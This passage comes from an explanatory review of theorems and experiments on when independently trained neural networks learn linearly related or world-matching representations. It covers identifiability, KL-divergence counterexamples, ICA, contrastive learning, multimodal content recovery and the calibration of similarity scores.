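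Their argument for uniqueness treats the output vectors as fixed, but training learns them too. With too few dimensions, several choices of these vectors can be equally good. Suppose that in the seaside town, the next scene has the same weather as the current one with probability 0.8 and, independently, the same place with probability 0.8. A two-dimensional model can fit both patterns exactly, so its optimal predictions are unique. A one-dimensional model can't fit both, and because the two patterns are equally strong, more than one set of predictions is optimal. Retrained models could then disagree, as JEPAs can when there is no spectral gap.

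### Early experiments on data and size

In 2020, Roeder and colleagues tested how close the representations of trained models come to the linear relationship in the theorem. They used canonical correlation, which finds weighted sums of one model's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's. The mean correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two representations. Because this procedure can find spurious correlations in noisy directions, they sometimes first reduced each representation to the directions in which it varied most.

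Their first experiment satisfied the premises by construction. The inputs were points in a plane, labelled with 18 classes by another trained network of the same design, so the models could represent the true predictions. Two networks with two-dimensional embeddings started from different random weights, and their mean correlation rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

The next experiment trained models on CIFAR-10 photographs with a contrastive method. Given a patch from the top half of a photograph, the model had to pick out the matching patch from the bottom half among patches from other photographs. Linear similarity between pairs of models rose during training, with more data, and as the hidden layers grew from 64 to 8,192 units. Huh and colleagues cite the rise with width, but the representation being compared always had 64 dimensions. Widening the hidden layers increased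 the network's capacity without adding dimensions in which the compared representations could differ.

Roeder and colleagues compared four released sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers were more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, but the four models differ in width and in how well they predict text. Marconato and colleagues' extension covers models of different widths, but not models with different predictions.

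### Close predictions with unrelated embeddings

Real models never make exactly equal predictions, so the theorem is useful only if nearly equal predictions imply nearly linear agreement. Let e(x) be the list of differences between the two models' log-odds for the M chosen outputs. Repeating the proof with these differences gives

f(x) = A f′(x) + (Lᵀ)⁻¹e(x)

The embeddings are therefore close to a linear match if the log-odds are close and L is not nearly singular. Training, however, does not control log-odds directly. Its usual measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single input is

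Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

summed over all outputs y. If p is the true distribution, this is the extra loss that a model incurs by predicting p′ instead. Each difference in log-probability is multiplied by the probability of the output. If one model gives a token a chance of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but the token contributes only about 0.000007 to the divergence.

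Nielsen and colleagues prove that this weighting removes the guarantee. For any positive bound, there are two models whose average KL divergence is below it but whose embeddings are not related by any linear map. Their construction is easiest to follow with four labels, when all images with the same label have the same embedding.

| Label | Embedding, first model | Embedding, second model |
|---|---|---|
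| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Ship | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

In each model, a label's output vector points in the same direction as its images and has length ρ. The second model is the same as the first, except that trucks and ships have swapped positions, both their images and their output vectors. No linear map takes the first model to the second, because the only one that leaves cats and dogs in place is the identity, which also leaves trucks in place. The best linear map accounts for only half of the variance.

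In both models, the correct label has the score ρ, two labels have the score 0, and the opposite label has the score −ρ. For an image of a cat, the models differ only in whether truck or ship is the opposite label. The KL divergence is the same for all four kinds of image:

ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ))

For ρ = 3 this is 0.129, and for ρ = 10 it is 0.00045. Lengthening the output vectors while keeping the embeddings fixed makes both models assign more probability to the correct label and less to the rest. But the models differ more on the relative probabilities of the other labels. Given a cat, the log-odds of truck against ship are −ρ in the first model and +ρ in the second.

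Nielsen and colleagues ran a simulation with labels spaced evenly around a circle. As they lengthened the output vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001, so the embeddings had almost no linear relation at any length.

The same construction works for the training loss when each input has a single correct label. Both models can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero while their embeddings remain unrelated. No optimal model exists here, because longer output vectors always lower the loss a little further. The exact theorem about optimal models therefore does not apply, even though training may appear almost finished.

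KL divergence can still be informative despite this result. If there are finitely many inputs and a second model's predictions approach those of a fixed model that meets the diversity condition, then the log-odds must also converge, and the embeddings approach a linear match. But no single threshold works for all models. The more confident the fixed model is, the closer the second model's predictions have to be to its own.

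### A distance that counts unlikely outputs

Nielsen and colleagues propose a different measure, the log-likelihood variance distance, which does not discount unlikely outputs. For each label y, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, over all inputs, of the log-odds of y against the reference label in the first model, and let ψ′(y) be the same for the second. The main part of the distance is the largest value, over the labels considered, of

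SD [ log p(y | x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y | x)/ψ′(y) ]

where SD is again the standard deviation over inputs. The full distance applies the same comparison to the reference label's own log-probabilities, and repeats the calculation with the roles of inputs and outputs exchanged. It also includes the differences between the scales ψ and ψ′, with a small weight, so that it is zero only for identical predictions.

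Dividing by ψ keeps the disagreement visible even when the models are very confident. In the four-label example, with cat as the reference, the expression for truck is 0.63 for every value of ρ. In the simulation, the full distance stayed between 1.316 and 1.318 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

If the distance is at most ε and some invertibility conditions hold, the dissimilarity between the two representations, which ranges from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. To compute it for the embeddings, one multiplies them by Lᵀ and L′ᵀ to get log-odds, scales each coordinate to variance 1, and takes 1 minus the mean singular value of their cross-covariance matrix. The dissimilarity between the output vectors is computed in the corresponding way and has the same bound.

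This appears to be the first guarantee of its kind, but it is weak for wide models. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. It also requires comparing all labels but one, including those the model almost never predicts. Ordinary training does little to make models agree on those labels.

### Clusters that change places after retraining

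To see whether such exchanges happen in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10, differing only in their random seeds. Each was a standard image network with its last hidden layer reduced to two units so that the embeddings could be plotted. Images with the same label formed clusters. Automobiles were next to trucks and cats were next to dogs in all ten networks, but airplanes were next to birds in only five.

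One network placed trucks between automobiles and ships, while another placed them between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55, and the log-likelihood variance distance between them was about 1.55.

These networks show that equal performance does not imply similar embeddings. Their predictions were about equally good but not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between them was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other.

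Two dimensions also make this kind of disagreement more likely. Each of ten clusters around a circle has only two immediate neighbours, so their order matters. In nine dimensions, ten clusters could all be equally far apart, and swapping two of them would be a reflection, which is a linear map. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be equally far apart, and which ones are close together could still vary.

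A second experiment tested the effect of network width. The inputs were 20,000 points in a plane, and each class consisted of two opposite slices of a circle. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, again with two-dimensional embeddings, and kept those that classified more than 90% of points correctly. With six classes, 16 networks passed at the smallest width and all 20 at the largest. Wider networks differed less from each other on average, in both predictions and representations, and these differences varied less from pair to pair. The trend was similar with 4, 10 and 18 classes, although few of the narrow networks passed when there were many classes.

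The predictions became closer as the networks grew wider, which supports the part of the capacity hypothesis about outputs. As in the experiments by Roeder and colleagues, the compared layer kept a fixed size while the layers before it grew. But the task is tiny, and the theorem doesn't explain why wider networks should agree about unlikely labels.

### A bound for earlier layers

Extending these results to earlier layers requires some limit on what the later layers can undo. Nelson and colleagues limit how much the later layers may distort distances. Split a network into f, which computes the hidden layer of interest, and g, which turns that layer into the output. Suppose that g changes the distance between any two nearby vectors by at most a factor of 1 + L, whether it stretches or shrinks it. (L is now a number, unrelated to the matrix above.) If all optimal networks compute the same outputs,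 then for any two of them there is a rigid motion U, a rotation combined with a shift and possibly a reflection, such that

‖f′(x) − U(f(x))‖ ≤ c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

for essentially every input x. Here Δ is the largest distance between any two vectors in the first network's layer, and c_D is a constant that depends only on the layer's dimension D. The less the later layers distort distances, the closer two networks are to having the same distances in the hidden layer. If L = 0, the layers match exactly up to a rigid motion, and every input has the same neighbours in both.

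The proof maps the first network's hidden layer to the second's by applying g and then inverting g′, which works because g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). Each step changes distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, so the two together change them by at most a factor of (1 + L)², or 1 + 2L + L². Since no distance exceeds Δ, none changes by more than about (2L + L²)Δ. A 2001 theorem by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä shows that any map that changes distances this little lies within c_D √(2L + L²) Δ of a rigid motion, which is a map that preserves all distances exactly.

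The proof also requires the later layers to be smooth and one-to-one, and the hidden vectors to fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A classifier's later layers often violate the one-to-one condition by merging inputs that earlier layers keep apart. If the hidden vectors form separate clusters, they don't fill a convex region, and two networks can preserve distances between nearby vectors but still arrange whole clusters differently, as when the trucks and ships changed places.

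Nelson and colleagues give the constant c₃ as about 18.8, which makes the bound very loose. With D = 3 and L = 0.01, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 2.7Δ, but shifting one set of vectors until a single point coincides with its counterpart already guarantees roughly 2Δ. For the theorem to guarantee an error of at most a tenth of Δ, the later layers could distort distances by no more than about 0.0014%. Real networks are unlikely to preserve distances closely enough for the bound itself to be useful, so the theorem is best read as identifying a quantity that should affect agreement.

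The bound has a further problem for language models. Nelson and colleagues apply it to earlier layers by treating the last hidden layer as the output. But the proof needs the outputs to be equal, and equal predictions determine the last hidden layer only up to a linear map. The three-token example shows why this matters. If the layer of interest is the last hidden layer itself, no later layers can cause distortion, so L = 0 and the bound would imply that the two models' embeddings differ by a rigid motion. Yet the matrix that relates them stretches one direction much more than another.

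Taking the log-odds as the output can repair the argument, because these are equal. The limit on distortion must then include the output vectors, but ordinary training does not require them to preserve distances. In a transformer, the later computation for one token also depends on the hidden vectors of other tokens, so f has to include the vectors of the whole passage, and D becomes very large.

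Nelson and colleagues cite work suggesting that common regularisation techniques push networks in the required direction by keeping layers close to a state in which they neither amplify nor damp small changes to the input. They acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to test directly.

### Removing the remaining rotation

Nelson and colleagues show that independent component analysis (ICA) can remove most of the remaining freedom. It works in two steps, applied to each model separately:

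1. Whitening the trained vectors reduces any invertible linear map between two representations to a rotation or reflection.
2. ICA rotates the whitened vectors to the axes that score highest on a chosen measure, usually one of how far the values along each axis are from a bell curve.

Suppose a whitened representation has two independent coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average fourth power of either coordinate is 1, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate is 0 with probability 1/2 and √2 or −√2 with probability 1/4 each, so the average fourth power is 2. The original coordinates are further from Gaussian, so ICA selects their axes from any starting rotation. It can't determine the order of the axes or which direction along each axis is positive. If the data were Gaussian, ICA couldn't distinguish one rotation from another.

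If two representations match up to a linear map with an error of at most ε, then after both steps they match up to the order and signs of the axes, with an error of at most Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ depend on the covariances and on the measure that ICA maximises. The theorem assumes that the best axes are clearly better than nearby ones and unique up to order and sign. ICA must also find corresponding solutions in both models, which its algorithms do not guarantee. Two models can meet these conditions even if no independent components exist. The axes belong to the processed vectors, so a match between the two models' axes does not imply that the networks' own units match.

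### Tests on trained networks

To test the effect of distortion, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short vector with one set of layers and reconstructs the image from that vector with another. The weight matrices preserved distances, so the only distortion came from the units, which multiplied negative inputs by a number α between 0 and 1. With three such layers in the reconstruction half, distances change by at most a factor of 1/α³, which is 1 for α = 1 and 8 for α = 0.5. As the theory predicts, when the reconstruction layers distorted distances less, the two autoencoders' vectors matched more closely after the best rigid motion.

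They then compared pairs of existing models trained on the same data with the same objective. One pair was two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and another was two ResNet-18 image classifiers. The other two pairs were masked autoencoders, which reconstruct an image from a version with parts hidden, and one of these pairs had models of different sizes. For each kind of transformation, the table gives the average distance between matching vectors after the best transformation of that kind, divided by the largest distance within the representation.

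| Pair of models | Reordering | Rotation and common scaling | Linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Nelson and colleagues conclude that the language models align very well up to a linear map and the masked autoencoders up to a rigid motion, as the two theorems predict. The results only partly support this. For Pythia, allowing any linear map instead of a rotation reduces the error by just 13%, and the remaining error is more than twice that of either pair of masked autoencoders, so most of the difference between the two language models is not linear. For the masked autoencoders, the same change reduces the error by 67% in one pair and 54% in the other, so they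 differ by considerably more than a rotation.

Imperfect training may explain the nonlinear difference between the language models, since their predictions need not agree about unlikely tokens. For the masked autoencoders, the size of the linear correction suggests that the later layers distort distances substantially. Comparisons between rows need some caution because a few outlying vectors can increase the largest distance, making every error in that row look smaller.

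ICA achieved between 25% (on Pythia) and 59% (on the first pair of masked autoencoders) of the improvement that the best rotation made over reordering alone. The best rotation uses matched examples from both models, whereas ICA finds each model's axes without them. This partial success means that the trained representations have some preferred axes in common, which perfectly Gaussian representations could not have.

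## Recovering the world's variables, and what one modality cannot see

Two models can share the same preferred axes even if those axes are not the variables that generated their data. Structural identifiability concerns whether a learned representation matches those variables. Suppose that hidden variables z vary independently of one another, and that a smooth, invertible function g turns them into an observation x = g(z). Nonlinear independent component analysis tries to recover z from many observations by finding an encoder whose outputs are also independent. The basic result is negative. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is not enough to recover z, because many very different encoders produce independent outputs.

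### Independent outputs that are not the true variables

Consider a world with two variables, temperature and wind speed, each measured in standard deviations from its average. They vary independently and each follows a bell curve, so a state at distance r from the average has probability density exp(−r²/2)/2π. A rotation leaves r unchanged. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees therefore gives two new variables,

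a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

which are again independent and have the same bell curves. A day that is one standard deviation warmer and windier than average moves from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0). A world that runs on a and b, with a generator that first rotates them back, would produce exactly the same observations, so no amount of data can tell the two worlds apart.

If g is linear, the problem arises only for Gaussian variables. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that linear ICA recovers independent, non-Gaussian variables up to order, sign and scale. The rotation matters little for convergence anyway, because two models that differ only by a rotation have the same kernel.

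Nonlinear encoders have far more freedom. Suppose an encoder rotates each state about the origin (the average state) by 60° × (r² − 1), where r is the state's distance from the origin. Each circle around the origin maps evenly onto itself, so the two coordinates are still independent and still follow bell curves. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) stay where they are, but (2, 0) moves to (−2, 0). Before the rotation, (2, 0) was closer to (1, 0) than (0, 1) was, at distance 1. Afterwards it is at distance 3, and (0, 1) is closer. The same method works for other distributions, because one can stretch each variable into a bell curve, apply the rotation and undo the stretching. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) notes that maps of this kind, which preserve the distribution, give the nonlinear problem infinitely many solutions.

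A construction that Darmois published in the early 1950s shows how easily variables can be made independent. A person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, because of how percentiles work. Height percentile among people of the same weight is likewise independent of weight. This gives two different pairs of independent variables, height with the first percentile and weight with the second, and either pair determines the person's height and weight exactly. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) makes the general point that changing the order of the variables gives a different solution. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could count as a true component, such as the brightness of a single pixel in a photograph.

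Models can still agree with one another, since networks with a common bias may all learn the same wrong variables. But the same freedom makes it hard to match two models' vectors without paired examples. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) found that making the distributions of real embeddings coincide did not match individual items, but that adding pairs for as little as 1% of the data was enough to match them.

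### What changing conditions add

Observations usually come with further information, such as their date. Suppose that in spring the temperature varies twice as widely as before, while the wind's variation stays the same. Temperature and wind are still independent, but the rotated variables a and b now have a correlation of −0.6. An encoder whose outputs must be independent in every season therefore can't use a and b.

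Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that generalises this example. In season τ, the log-density of each variable zᵢ consists of a fixed part and a part λᵢ(τ)qᵢ(zᵢ), whose strength λᵢ changes with the season. The log-density of an observation x also includes a term for how much g stretches space at that point. This term is the same in all seasons, so subtracting the log-density in a reference season removes it, along with the fixed parts:

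log p_τ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(0)] qᵢ(zᵢ) + constant

The left side depends only on the observations, so any other set of variables that explains the same data must give the same sum. If there are more seasons than variables, and the seasons differ enough, these equations imply that a linear map relates the two sets of qᵢ. Linear ICA can then remove that map. Roeder and colleagues used the same trick in their proof when they divided by the probability of a reference output.

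The recovery is not complete. If only the variances change, qᵢ is the square of zᵢ, so the encoder can learn how unusual the temperature is but not whether the day is hot or cold. We can check on real data whether the observations are distributed differently in different seasons, but not whether the hidden variables stay independent within each season. Any observed label, such as the country or the person, can replace the season if the statistics change with it. Vafidis et al. and Lachapelle et al. showed that labelled tasks can also supply the extra structure.

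### Positive pairs on a sphere

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, get the extra structure from positive pairs. They assume that the world state z is equally likely to be anywhere on the surface of a sphere, and that a positive pair consists of observations of z and a second state z′, whose probability density given z is proportional to exp(κ z·z′). So z′ tends to lie near z, with no preferred direction, and a larger κ keeps it closer. Different states must produce different observations. The encoder's output vectors have as many dimensions as z and all have the same length, and the encoder learns to pick an observation's true partner out of many random ones.

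Let h(z) be the vector that the encoder gives to the observation of z. The proof has three steps.

1. As the number of random alternatives grows, the loss approaches, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the distribution that the model implies, which is proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z′)/T), where T is the temperature.
2. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. If the vectors have length r = √(Tκ), both exponents equal κ at z′ = z, so the normalising factors must be equal too. This leaves h(z)·h(z′) = r² z·z′ for every pair of states.
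3. Let e₁, …, e_N be the coordinate axes of the world. By step 2, the vectors h(eᵢ)/r are perpendicular and have length 1, and the coordinate of h(z) along each of them is r zᵢ. The encoder has therefore rotated the world and multiplied it by r.

In such a world, the PMI of two states is κ z·z′ plus a constant. The theorem thus adds to Huh and colleagues' co-occurrence argument the premise that things occur together exactly to the extent that they are close in the world's coordinates. With this premise, representations that agree on the PMI also agree with z.

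Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated worlds with ten variables, which a random nonlinear network turned into observations. When all the assumptions held, a linear readout from the contrastive encoder explained 99.4% of the variance in the true variables, compared with 67% for a readout from the raw observations. With other distributions of states and pairs, the figure stayed above 98% except when the states were more tightly concentrated than the pairs. It fell sharply in that case because the encoder can't distinguish true partners from random ones. A linear readout can succeed even if the encoder distorts distances, so these scores don't test whether distances are preserved when the assumptions fail.

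If the world is shaped like a box, measuring distance within pairs differently can recover the individual variables, up to order, sign and scale. The match with individual variables was at least 98.6% when the assumptions held. In simulations without a box-shaped output space, it fell to between 44% and 60% if either the true pairs or the model's assumed pairs followed a Gaussian, because the Gaussian's rotational symmetry again makes the axes impossible to identify.

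### Classes as overlapping clusters

Ordinary classification can recover the world's variables too, according to Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*. In their model, each class c has a centre v_c on a sphere, and its members scatter around the centre with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). The classes overlap, so a photograph of a dog can resemble a cat to a greater or lesser degree. If the classes are equally common, the true log-odds of class c against class c′ are

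κ (v_c − v_c′)·z

An optimal classifier must produce the same log-odds. Roeder and colleagues' argument then applies with the world in place of the second model, so if enough classes point in different directions, the last hidden layer f(x) is a linear function of z.

Suppose the world is a circle, κ is 2, and the centres are (1, 0) for dogs, (0, 1) for cats and (−1, 0) for horses. A dog at (0.8, 0.6) has log-odds of 0.4 against cat and 3.2 against horse, and these two numbers determine its position. Another dog, at (0.8, −0.6), has log-odds of 2.8 and 3.2. Both dogs have the same label, but the classifier has to represent the difference between them because the first could more easily be a cat.

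In simulations with five variables and 100 classes, a linear readout explained 99.8% of the variance in the true variables. With 20 variables it explained 82.1%. When the members of each class lay very close to its centre (κ = 50), it explained only 65.5%. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that such crowding may explain the fall. Tight clusters make most labels very unlikely, so the result also fits Nielsen and colleagues' point that the training loss hardly constrains the log-odds of such labels.

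They next trained networks to recognise the category of simple objects in standard image collections and looked for other properties in the last hidden layer. In the Shapes 3D collection, a linear readout from a convolutional network's hidden layer correlated with object size at 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a readout from the pixels. The theorem can't explain this success, because the collection's four object shapes give only three independent log-odds, while the hidden layer had 512 units. The network must have kept information about size for some other reason, perhaps because training did not push it to discard that information.

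The test on natural photographs used ImageNet-X, in which people marked properties such as whether an object's texture or shape is unusual or the image is darker than normal. Reizinger and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect these properties from the second-to-last layer of two networks trained to label ImageNet photographs. The classifiers detected most properties significantly better than chance. Linear classifiers could also detect some properties, including brightness, from the pixels or from an untrained network. Beating chance on a yes-or-no property is a much weaker result than recovering the variables that generated the image, and Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the marked properties are probably not those variables.

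### Which premises one can check

| Theorem | Open to a check on real data | Not open to a check without the true variables |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | The procedure that makes the pairs; the even spread of the learned vectors; the spread of learned pairs around each vector | Whether the world's variables are evenly spread on a sphere; whether pairs vary equally in all directions; the number of variables; whether each state has its own observation |
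| Reizinger and colleagues | The number and frequency of classes; whether the output vectors span the hidden layer | Whether each class scatters around its centre as assumed; the number of variables; whether each state has its own observation |

The theorem can't cover the whole layer tested in one of the two ImageNet networks, because that layer has 2,048 units and 1,000 classes give at most 999 independent log-odds. The other network's layer has 768 units, so the theorem could cover it.

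Nelson and colleagues object that nobody can verify the assumption about pairs in Zimmermann's theorem without access to the true variables. If the assumption holds, the learned vectors should spread evenly over the sphere and learned pairs should scatter around each other as assumed, and one can check both. If either check fails, a premise is false or training was inadequate. If both succeed, the learned vectors are one set of variables that satisfies the premises, and by the theorem every other such set is a rotation of it. But one can't tell from the photographs whether the variables that generated them belong to this family.

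### When each observation shows only part of the state

Both theorems assume that an observation determines the whole world state, which a photograph rarely does and a short caption never does. A third group of theorems concerns only the part of the state that two observations share.

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), the two observations are altered copies of one image, such as crops or versions with distorted colours. The hidden variables consist of content, which is identical in both copies, and style, which can change. The variables need not be independent, and content may influence style. In its idealised form, training minimises

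E‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ − H(f(x))

where H is the entropy, which is highest when the vectors spread evenly over the available space. Let that space be a cube with as many dimensions as the content. An encoder that depends only on content and fills the cube evenly makes the first term zero and the entropy as high as possible, and Darmois's construction provides one. Every optimal encoder must therefore achieve both. Because each style variable changes in some of the pairs, an encoder with a first term of zero can't depend on style. And if a smooth function of the content fills the cube evenly, it can't merge different contents. The result is an invertible recoding of the content.

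This objective does not determine the recoding any further, because a volume-preserving twist inside the cube leaves both terms unchanged. Within the content, the ambiguity of nonlinear ICA therefore remains. Zimmermann's pairs remove it because they connect different states that lie close together. Pairs with identical content do not show which contents are similar. Li found the same gap in the theorem of Balestriero and LeCun.

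In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) extend the theorem to two modalities with different generators, such as a camera and a microphone, where each modality may have variables that don't affect the other. They prove that contrastive training on paired data recovers the shared content, again up to an invertible recoding. An observation now has to determine only the variables that generated it, so a caption that fits thousands of photographs is no longer a counterexample.

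However, the content must be exactly the same in both observations. If captions named the wrong colour in even 1% of pairs, colour would count as style, and the ideal encoder would discard it completely. Real encoders probably keep such a variable, since ignoring it would reduce the spread of their representations more than it would improve the agreement within pairs.

### Shape, colour and viewpoint

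Suppose a scene has one of four shapes, one of four colours and one of four viewpoints, all equally common and independent. (The theorems assume continuous variables, but discrete ones are easier to count.) A photograph distinguishes all 64 scenes, so it carries 6 bits of information. The caption names only the shape, which takes 2 bits. If an image encoder and a text encoder train together on such pairs, they keep only what the photograph and caption share, which is the shape. The image encoder therefore loses colour and viewpoint, and both encoders end up with four distinct vectors.

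A third modality can help recover part of what the caption omits. If pencil sketches show shape and viewpoint, photographs and sketches share both. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) proves that one can recover the variables common to any subset of the modalities, up to a smooth invertible recoding. Colour appears only in the photographs, so this theorem doesn't cover it. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) also recovers variables that appear in only one modality, but it assumes in addition that the causal links between variables are sparse.

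Theorems about joint training do not explain why separately trained models agree, because joint training makes the encoders match by design. A separately trained image model would make the same distinctions as the caption model only if its training pairs differed in both colour and viewpoint, as in Balestriero and LeCun's account of modality-specific detail.

Many image models presumably keep all three variables. Their neighbour score with the caption model then depends on how much weight they give each variable. The table compares three image models that each distinguish all 64 scenes. The caption model gives the same vector to all 16 scenes of a given shape, so with k = 15 each scene's neighbours in that model are the other 15 scenes of its shape.

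| Variable that dominates distances in the image model | Expected mutual nearest-neighbour score (k = 15) |
|---|---|
| Shape | 1 |
| None; all three count equally | 0.53 |
| Viewpoint | 0.20 |

Chance is 0.24, so the third model scores slightly below it, even though a readout could recover the shape from this model perfectly.

### Denser captions and a proposed ceiling

Huh and colleagues recognise that modalities can carry different information. Language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no obvious image expresses a belief in free speech. They propose that alignment is capped by the mutual information between the two inputs, which measures how much one reveals about the other, and by the capacity of each model.

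Shared information does have such a ceiling. Processing an input can't add information about another input, so the vectors for a photograph and its caption share at most as much information as the photograph and caption themselves, which is 2 bits in the example, however good the models are. Mutual information alone doesn't set a ceiling on the neighbour score. With k = 15 the score can reach 1, although the caption carries only a third of the information in the photograph. With k = 3 the same two models would score only 0.20, because the caption model's 3 neighbours would be chosen at random from 15 identical captions. A score of 0.16 on real captions therefore can't be converted into an amount of missing information.

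Huh and colleagues did test the direction of the effect. They used photographs with detailed descriptions from the Densely Captioned Images collection and had the language model LLaMA3-8B-Instruct summarise each description at several lengths, keeping as much of the important visual information as possible. Alignment between language and vision models, averaged over all the models they tested, rose with caption length.

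Since the photographs were the same throughout, only the text can explain the rise. Longer captions carry more information, but they may also produce more stable vectors, because Huh and colleagues averaged the language model's vectors over all the words in a caption. Testing captions padded with uninformative words would separate the two explanations. Huh and colleagues call their test preliminary and leave open whether the ceiling matters in practice. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, which rewards only the information the two share, yet it does very well on purely visual tasks.

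### What a recovered variable is about

Even perfect recovery would not settle what a representation is about. If an encoder's output is an invertible function of shape, it is also an invertible function of anything else that corresponds one-to-one with shape, such as the word in the caption. Landau and Keren illustrated this difficulty with a state that occurs in response to dogs and also to badly lit horses. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called it the disjunction problem, because the state matches "dog or badly lit horse" better than it matches "dog". Covariation alone therefore cannot explain why the state is mistaken when a horse causes it. The identifiability theorems exclude such cases by assuming that every observation determines its variables, which means that no horse ever looks exactly like a dog.

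One influential answer, teleosemantics, ties what a state represents to its function, usually the one evolution selected it for. In a standard objection, lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate would behave normally, but on this view its states would represent nothing because it has no evolutionary history. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which states can also acquire functions through learning, once they reliably contribute to success. Trained networks could meet that condition, but two models with the same kernel could then represent different things if their later layers used it for different tasks.

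Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that identifiability concerns which structure one can reliably recover, and doesn't establish which entities exist. When several descriptions fit the evidence equally well, the evidence supports only what they have in common. Temperature and wind fit the weather data as well as the rotated variables a and b do. Both descriptions give the same distance between any two days, so the data support those distances, but not one pair of axes over the other. If the twisted variables are also admissible, the descriptions no longer agree on distances, and the data support only the distinctions between days.

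This is close to structural realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories get the relations in the world right even when they are wrong about the things those relations connect. It gives the Platonic hypothesis a defensible meaning, that models converge on relations and no set of coordinates is the true one. How much structure survives depends on which descriptions one admits, and further evidence can rule some of them out. Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but bringing a magnet near them shows that one is magnetised. Similarly, if the sentiment of a text always changes together with its topic, no method can separate the two without texts in which only one of them changes.

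## Which kinds of agreement are measured, and which theories they fit

If models converge on relations between inputs, measurements should show which relations, and the theories differ on which to expect. A shared co-occurrence kernel, or agreement up to a rotation, implies that the distance between any two inputs is the same across models. Agreement up to a linear map allows these distances to differ, and agreement up to a recoding allows even an input's neighbours to differ. Huh and colleagues found a clear trend in shared neighbours but only a weak one in centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities of all pairs. Four studies from 2026 re-examined that result, mostly using the same captioned images and model families.

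### Scores that rise without any agreement

Two unrelated representations rarely have a similarity score of exactly zero. Suppose two layers with d₁ and d₂ units represent n inputs as independent random vectors. Each measured covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is small, but there are d₁d₂ of them, and their squares add up to about d₁d₂/(n − 1). Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of centred kernel alignment therefore grows with width, roughly in proportion to the number of units per input. This ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the models they compared. The chance level of the neighbour score does not depend on width.

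Depth has a similar effect because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and a deeper model has more pairs that could score high by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images. They recompute the score for every pair of layers, using the same shuffle throughout, and take the maximum again. Many such shuffles show what the whole procedure yields when there is no relationship. If τ is the 95th percentile of these scores, the calibrated score is

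max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

where s is the original score. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.25, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, calibration reduced the correlation between centred kernel alignment and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for a score based on the best rotation between the two sets of vectors, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score. A version of centred kernel alignment that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how close. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

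### When the correction hides a trend

Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the maximum score over pairs of layers can itself remove a trend. The threshold τ is set by the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest score.

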